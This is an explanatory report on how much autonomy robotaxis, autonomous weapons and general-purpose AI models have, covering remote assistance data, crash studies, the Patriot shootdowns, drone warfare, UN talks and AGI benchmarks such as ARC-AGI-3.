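Waymo's staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate its cars. The closest they come to driving is a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to get off a fast road. As of February, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla, which has run robotaxis in Austin since June 2025, lets its staff drive a car directly as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can drive it no faster than 10.

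All seven companies gave assurances that their cars would not act on dangerous advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office, cites a case from early 2026 investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that examines transport accidents. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Although the car could reject advice, it did not correct the agent's mistake.

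### How often cars get help

None of the companies would tell Markey how often their staff step in. His office argued that frequent help would undermine their claims about autonomy. But California's regulator collects figures, and Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the state between July and September 2026, about four for every hundred rides or one every 200 miles.

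The count probably understates how often cars request help, since many requests never lead to a stop. It may also overstate how much they need the help, because Waymo's cars sometimes request it when they could confidently proceed without it. Motional's letter gives some idea of how the need changes. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles. After the cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding objects, the share fell to about 6%, although Motional did not give the total number of sessions.

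Waymo has too few agents on duty for someone to be watching each car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet was then driving about 4 million miles a week. At California's later rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, it would make around 117 stops an hour, fewer than two per agent. A team of that size can easily handle this load as long as the cars do not all need help at once.

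### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

*Rise of the machines*, by the IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), is the most careful independent comparison of robotaxis with human drivers. Robotaxi companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to identify crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. They excluded duplicates, crashes on private land and cases where the automation was off. Of the remaining 736 crashes, 159 met this criterion, including doubtful cases.

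Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so a crash rate could be calculated only for Waymo. Its cars had 64 such crashes with no driver on board in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo's overall rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes, its rate was slightly higher.

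The method depends on judgement, and the results have other limits. The study left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a person. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside to hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still be less safe than an alert person. The study also provides little evidence about deaths, because Waymo had no fatal crashes but human drivers would have only about one in 50 million miles.

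Waymo's own newer figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its benchmark is also for ordinary streets, but it adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo chose the method, though it publishes enough data for others to check the result. Together with the independent study, these figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on the streets where researchers have compared them. This evidence can't be extended to Tesla or Zoox, whose mileage is not public.

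### Tempe and San Francisco

Two earlier crashes, in which people had given up control in different ways, ended the driverless programmes of the companies involved. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, so although she was nominally on the loop, she did not see the danger and could not intervene. The NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive.

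In San Francisco in October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her and probably injuring her further. No person ordered this manoeuvre, and no driver was on board to prevent it.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, and Waymo designs its cars to do so whether or not remote staff have confirmed the crash. Cruise's car pulled over without recognising where the pedestrian was. This gives some support to the independence claim, because the car selected a harmful movement that nobody wanted. But its engineers had planned that response, and the car used it after assessing the situation incorrectly, so the case is far from one of a machine with its own aims.

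Less serious incidents continued in 2026. The NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disrupted emergency crews.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city and knocked out mobile networks. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) quotes a company statement that the outage caused "a concentrated spike"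 in these requests. Staff fell behind, leaving cars stopped in the road awaiting replies.

Some robotaxis then blocked others. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote staff treat each car separately. Stopping when in doubt can be dangerous when hundreds of cars do it in the same few streets, even though it is a safe rule for one car. Trading firms caused the same kind of trouble when they withdrew during the flash crash.

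San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, and the city's emergency services told the state regulator of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. 911 dispatchers also had long waits, though the city said its records were not a full account. At a hearing in January, Waymo's representative would not say how many cars had stalled (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). Waymo later voluntarily gave the regulator its data on the stoppages.

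Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure". This fits the tool claim well, since people had decided when cars should ask for confirmation and how many staff would answer. It also casts doubt on the view that more human approval always makes a machine safer, because the cars got through thousands of dark junctions and many were held up by a human check. Some of the cars' questions may have been justified, though, and a car that went ahead without an answer might have hit somebody.

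### One car and a whole fleet

No car in these cases pursued a purpose of its own. A robotaxi chooses every movement of a trip, but a passenger or the company initiates the trip. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of the miles that Waymo drove in California had no rider aboard. A car that drives empty to where customers may soon appear is still serving the company's business.

A car is also physically limited. It can kill people, but only those within reach, and it eventually needs charging. If it loses contact with remote staff, it is designed to find somewhere to pull over. A company can also withdraw its cars, as Cruise did within weeks of the 2023 crash.

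The limits are looser for a fleet, because its cars share software. A drunk driver's impairment affects only one car, but a bad rule in a robotaxi's software can affect every car that meets the same conditions. Repairs can also reach the whole fleet. Three days after the power cut, Waymo announced changes to how its software handles outages, and Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that they would go to all its cars.

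Crash rates per mile are a poor guide to this kind of risk. They average over millions of mostly ordinary miles, and a stationary robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may not appear in them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of cars could stall after an earthquake, flood or fire. Koopman wants regulators to make companies prove they can handle an earthquake properly. According to a briefing for the California State Assembly (2026), the rules that the state's DMV adopted in April 2026 are its biggest change since it first allowed driverless cars in 2018, and they expand data collection and add new enforcement powers.

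## Do people still direct autonomous weapons?

People decide when to launch an autonomous weapon or switch it on, but the weapon then picks what to attack. The soldier using it may specify only an area and a kind of target. Armed forces have had weapons like this for decades, and most of the older ones follow simple rules that engineers wrote. More recently, software trained to recognise vehicles and people in camera images has become cheap enough to put on small drones.

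### The American and Red Cross definitions

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage [attack] targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) points out, so a gun that fires by itself is autonomous even if its crew can stop it. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous", even if it steers itself to them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a human in the loop, and supervised autonomous weapons, which an operator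 can override, with having a human on the loop.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define what level is appropriate. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, but they can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the government to limit these waivers. Some defensive systems are exempt from senior review. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision extended this exemption to systems that protect unmanned vehicles, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people.

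The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition but puts more weight on what the user does not know. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) explains that such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a generalised target profile. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

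### One attack, step by step

An attack has five main steps: searching for a target, identifying it, deciding to strike, striking, and assessing the result. The table shows who or what does each step for four weapons. The first three are attacking a radar vehicle on land, and the fourth is defending a ship against a missile.

| Step | Remotely flown drone | Drone with automatic terminal guidance | Anti-radar loitering munition | Ship's close-in gun, automatic mode |
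|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The crew steers the camera | The pilot flies the drone and looks through its camera | People choose the area, and the munition circles there listening for radar signals | The gun's radar scans the sky |
| Identify | The crew and analysts study the video | The pilot recognises the vehicle | The munition compares the signal with a stored list | The gun checks the object's speed and path |
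| Decide | A commander approves the strike | The pilot locks the drone on to the vehicle | The munition decides, within limits set before launch | The gun decides, unless the crew holds its fire |
| Strike | The crew fires and guides a missile | The drone steers itself over the last stretch | The munition dives at the signal | The gun fires |
| Assess | The crew watches the video | The pilot of another drone often watches | People check later whether the radar has gone quiet | The gun checks, and fires again if necessary |

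Israel's Harpy is the best-known loitering munition of the kind in the table. For many other loitering munitions, an operator watches a video feed and picks the target, so the term alone does not show how autonomous a weapon is.

The drone with terminal guidance and the anti-radar munition both fly the last part of the attack alone. They differ in whether a person chose the particular vehicle being attacked. An older version of the Department of Defense directive preserves this distinction. If an unmanned craft loses contact, the semi-autonomous weapons it carries must not attack anything an operator had not already selected.

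The ship's gun can carry out all five steps without a person, yet it is the least controversial of the four. It fires only at fast objects approaching the ship, usually at sea and far from civilians, and the crew can switch it off. It still makes mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, the gun on the American frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse enemy radar, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

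### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. In one mode a crew member must approve each launch, and in another the system fires unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The plane also failed to answer the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault on board. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Britain's board of inquiry found that the criteria for classifying such missiles were much too broad for the weapons Iraq had. It also found that the army had trained Patriot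 crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who helped draft the 2012 directive, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in case the unit had to respond. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

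In 2005, the Defense Science Board found that the Patriot system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks its designers expected. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, so an object on the screen was far more likely to be a friend than an enemy. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, also blamed training that had taught crews to follow drills and not to question the machine. The same kind of over-reliance affects drivers of partly automated cars.

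The tool claim accounts for both shootdowns, since people wrote the broad criteria, chose the automatic mode and trained the crews. But the Tornado case shows that human approval may add little. The crew approved the launch, but they had a minute to decide and little information besides the software's classification.

### What the UN panel reported about Libya

In March 2021, a panel of experts monitoring the UN arms embargo on Libya reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had hunted retreating soldiers a year earlier with drones and with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries explosives. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Many news outlets took this to mean that a machine had chosen to attack people, perhaps for the first time.

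The passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone without human direction. The panel described what the weapons could do, but it did not identify a strike in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, or anyone killed in such a strike. It also wrote that the retreating forces were "remotely engaged", which suggests that people were controlling at least some of the weapons. Even a drone that has lost its data link may be flying at a target its pilot selected beforehand.

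The manufacturer's evidence is not much better. STM's chief executive said in 2021 that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. But he had a commercial reason to say so, and STM had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities. Data from the drone or its controller could show what happened, but none has become public.

### Drones in Ukraine

Much more is known about how drones with some autonomy work in Ukraine. Both armies jam radio links, and a pilot often loses the signal near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low. Automatic terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack if the pilot locked it on to a target before losing the signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from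 10–20% to around 70–80%. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. Pilots controlled the drones through Russian mobile networks. According to the service, drones that lost the signal used AI to continue along a planned route to a target people had already chosen.

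Groups of drones also make some decisions together. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in combat more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. People chose the target and approved the attack, while the drones worked out when each should drop its bombs.

The clearest claim that a drone chooses its own targets concerns a Russian model, the V2U. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that the drone could use AI to search for and select targets, and that it carried a small computer suited to processing images. This is an enemy's account based largely on the drone's parts and, like the Libya passage, it doesn't show that the drone selected its own targets in a given attack.

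Developers need combat images to train better software of this kind. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence-technology agency, Brave1, and the American company Palantir set up a secure system where developers can train models on battlefield data. They began with software for detecting and intercepting attack drones, which are much easier than soldiers to distinguish from civilians.

### Does a commander who launches a weapon direct it?

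Those who say yes point out that commanders have long used weapons that complete an attack on their own. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes munitions that had "a degree of self-governance" after a person fired them. An artillery crew cannot see who is standing where a shell will land, and a munition that attacks only radars may kill fewer bystanders than a barrage. On this view, a commander who knows the weapon and chooses the area, the time and the kind of target has directed it. If the law required a person to approve every shot, a ship's gun would be useless against an incoming missile, because the missile would hit before anyone could approve the shot.

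Critics reply that an artillery crew at least chooses where and when the shell lands. They want "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013 and that still has no agreed definition. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier decisions cannot replace control while a weapon is in use, and that weapons may therefore have to work at human speed. It cites a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which recommends combining several kinds of control, including limits on the types of target and on where the weapon is used, and supervision by people who can step in.

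Approving a class of targets gives a commander little control if the class is broad or the weapon searches for a long time. A commander may approve attacks on tanks in a valley for the next six hours, but in the fifth hour refugees may enter the valley, or a tank's crew may try to surrender. Learned software also makes it harder to know what has been approved. A commander can check a list of radar signals written by engineers, but if the weapon uses a model that learned from images what a tank looks like, approving "tanks" means approving whatever the model classifies as a tank, which may include a tractor in poor light.

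Human approval of each target can also be a weak form of control if it takes only seconds. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender marked for attack in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. If the officers' account is right, a person approved every strike but rarely examined the evidence.

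The critics are right that neither launching a weapon nor approving its attack is enough by itself to count as directing it. People direct a weapon by launching it only to the extent that the launch settles what it will hit. The ship's gun and the Ukrainian drone with a locked target do well by this test, even though the gun has nobody in its loop. The crew that shot down the Tornado did badly despite being in the loop, and a munition searching a busy area for hours would also do badly. None of these cases involves a weapon with aims of its own. The shootdowns happened because machines misidentified what they had detected and people had little time or reason to doubt them. Such errors put people at risk from actions their own side never intended, but they are poor evidence for the bolder half of the independence claim.

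### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its 128 member states met in Geneva but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave a group of experts two more years, through 2028, to draft an "international instrument". The states will then decide whether it should be binding.

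The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a treaty, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss chair called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

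Agreement is harder because governments define autonomous weapons differently. Breaking Defense notes that China tends to count only weapons that have no human oversight and that nobody can shut off. This lets China support a ban that would exclude the vast majority of weapons any military might want, including a ship's gun with an off switch. Under the definition in China's 2018 paper for the talks, the weapon must also be able to learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect. Such a weapon would be close to what the independence claim warns about, but very different from the weapons in use.

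### AI companies and the Pentagon

In the United States, the argument is now partly about contract terms. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier could not dictate how the military used a lawful product.

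On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation of the company.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. Its published wording bars the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". How much this rules out depends largely on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic's exception did not depend on the directive, which may be why the Pentagon objected to it. Both companies make general-purpose models, so their terms would not affect the guidance software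 on a small drone or the Patriot's classification rules.

### What the United States and China said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the week of the Geneva conference. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they had already agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention weapons or military decisions in connection with AI.

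The military part comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The second version is much narrower, since a single drone strike is hardly a major operation.

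This agreement did not appear in any written statement. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reported that neither government had released a joint text on AI or explained how they would enforce the commitment. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). That commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of the 2026 agreement covers far more, but it does not say at which step a person must act, so a commander who launches a munition to search an area for hours might satisfy it.

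## How far are today's systems from general intelligence, and does the risk depend on it?

Trading programs, robotaxis and guided drones are narrow systems, while models such as Claude and GPT are general-purpose and can write software, translate contracts and plan holidays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes further, and usually means a system that can do most of the mental work people do, about as well as they do it. Some sceptics and some people who fear AI both make the risk depend on generality. The sceptics think AI will stay a tool until it reaches AGI, and those who fear it assume that an AGI would no longer be under anyone's direction.

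### Three accounts of intelligence

The broadest account comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions and noticed that most describe someone who pursues goals in surroundings that he or she cannot fully foresee. They therefore defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

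intelligence of agent π = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment, and simpler environments count for more. One with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. A chess program does very well in one environment but fails in almost all the others, so its total is low. Nobody can calculate the total for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition and explores practical substitutes.

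*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills rather than as skill itself, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new card game equally well, one after fifty practice games and the other after fifty million. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Chess misled people because nobody is born knowing it, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, while a chess program may owe its skill entirely to the intelligence of its programmers.

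*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they cover. Its examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
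| 3. Expert | In the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly, a writing checker | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | In the top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They did not settle which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass, so it is hard to place a model that proves theorems better than nearly anyone but makes elementary mistakes on other tasks. They grade autonomy on a separate scale, from AI used as a tool to AI acting as an agent.

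### Putting a number on generality

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make AGI measurable. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and splits this into ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth ten points and is measured with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people.

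GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only four out of ten points for vision and none for storing new long-term memories. The project's website still listed only those two models in August 2026, so its highest score is for a system that is now well behind the best.

The total also depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculated it with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together, so a single very low score greatly reduces the result. On general knowledge, GPT-4 had perfect marks in four subjects and zero in culture. Its ordinary average was 80, but its geometric mean was about 6, even with a tiny number in place of the zero. Another problem is that a test that works well on people does not necessarily measure the same thing in a machine, as *Definitional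 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers repeatedly mistook a program's success for a first step along a continuous road to human-level intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey could make steady progress by climbing taller and taller trees, but it would never reach the moon that way.

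Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). People had seen Deep Blue's chess, IBM Watson's quiz victory and GPT-3's fluent prose as steps towards general intelligence. Mitchell thought these systems all lacked common sense, the vast knowledge of how objects and people behave that humans use without noticing. She argued that success at one task is poor evidence of how much remains to be done, but not that machines could never have common sense.

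Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, makes a version of this argument about language models themselves. He accepts that they are useful but considers them a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models take in as text. He thinks a machine needs a "world model", which predicts how its actions will affect its surroundings, along with lasting memory and the ability to plan.

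In talks in 2023, LeCun also argued that errors compound because a language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With one error in a thousand and 5,000 pieces, that probability is less than 1%. By this reasoning, long chains of thought should nearly always fail.

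### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

If these arguments are right, a language model should struggle with an unfamiliar problem that text does not help with. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of almost exactly this kind. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built 135 small games and kept 110 of them private. Each game is a grid of coloured cells without words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, notice that a shape vanishes when the block touches it, and guess that the aim is to clear the board. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

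The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. People can therefore solve every game, though one person might not solve them all. The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI took, then squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI gets 25% for that level. Harder levels count for more, and the foundation stops a system that uses five times as many actions as people do.

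In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). Because of the squaring, a model that finished every level with 19% more actions than the human player would score about 70%, so the score is not the percentage of games solved.

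The standard scores are the safer guide because the software around a model, known as a harness, can contain a good deal of human insight. In one of the foundation's trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed after studying a few of the public games. On another game it scored zero both ways. A setup adapted to a company's models may give much less help, but the foundation keeps such setups off its official leaderboard because it wants to know what the model can do with an unfamiliar problem.

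Training could also have inflated the results. The foundation believes companies had trained their models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. While solving one such puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the test's number code for colours, although the prompt did not include it. The foundation deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but does not rule it out.

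The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from under 1% to more than 70% in eight months is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat familiar patterns, even if targeted training explains some of it. It is also better evidence of progress toward general intelligence than Deep Blue's chess was, because ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to learn new tasks, which Chollet said earlier tests did not measure. But the games are short and turn-based, and they don't test most of what Mitchell means by common sense.

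The foundation counts "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests and describes it as a cornerstone of autonomy. In the standard instructions, the model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but it has to work out what winning involves. Doing so shows skill in interpreting an assigned goal, but is little evidence for the bolder half of the independence claim, that a system could acquire goals nobody gave it.

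### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI also produced a famous result in mathematics in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had gone unproved since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

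Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work, in which he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The AI system helped to do what no mathematician had managed alone, but its autonomy was limited, since a person brought it to the problem and steered much of the work.

The proof also bears on the sceptics' arguments. LeCun assumes in his arithmetic that errors build up uncorrected, but a system working in Lean can find out that a step is invalid and try another. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in the spring that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics written in Lean meets both conditions unusually well. Running a school or settling a border dispute does not, so the proof is weaker evidence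 about that kind of work. The proof still differs from Deep Blue's victory, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose system that people also use to write letters and fix software.

### What still falls short

Today's systems still perform unevenly. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described leading systems that could answer expert science questions but had trouble counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so some of these examples may be out of date. The number of remaining gaps is hard to judge, partly because, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing tests miss parts of human thinking and seldom include a solid comparison with people.

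A more basic weakness is that language models don't ordinarily retain what they learn on the job. An accountant who masters a firm's billing system in January still knows it in June. A model can work out how a system behaves during a task, but using the model doesn't ordinarily change the numbers that make it up, so it starts the next task without that experience unless somebody supplies a record of it. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, the model is told that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they won't be enough for jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience. They gave GPT-5 no points for retaining what it learns, and their project had not tested later models on this.

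The usual definitions of general intelligence leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues do not require it, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not score it, so a system could qualify without being able to change a tyre. Robotaxis are among the most successful machines that AI controls, but they do only one job and still sometimes need remote help.

Current systems are not generally intelligent if the term requires an adult's full range of abilities, and they lack more than physical skill. But they have become far better at learning unfamiliar games since March, and Hendrycks and colleagues already considered 2025's models far smarter than well-educated people at some specific tasks.

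### Generality and autonomy

A system can be general without having much autonomy, and it can have a great deal of autonomy without being general.

| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A grammar checker that suggests corrections | A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel |
| General-purpose | A chatbot that answers a question and waits | A coding agent that works overnight with a command line |

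In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score autonomy and generality separately, each from 0 to 5. They give Waymo's car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, and ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. The scores are judgements, but it is hard to dispute that the car acts more freely than the chatbot and can do fewer kinds of thing.

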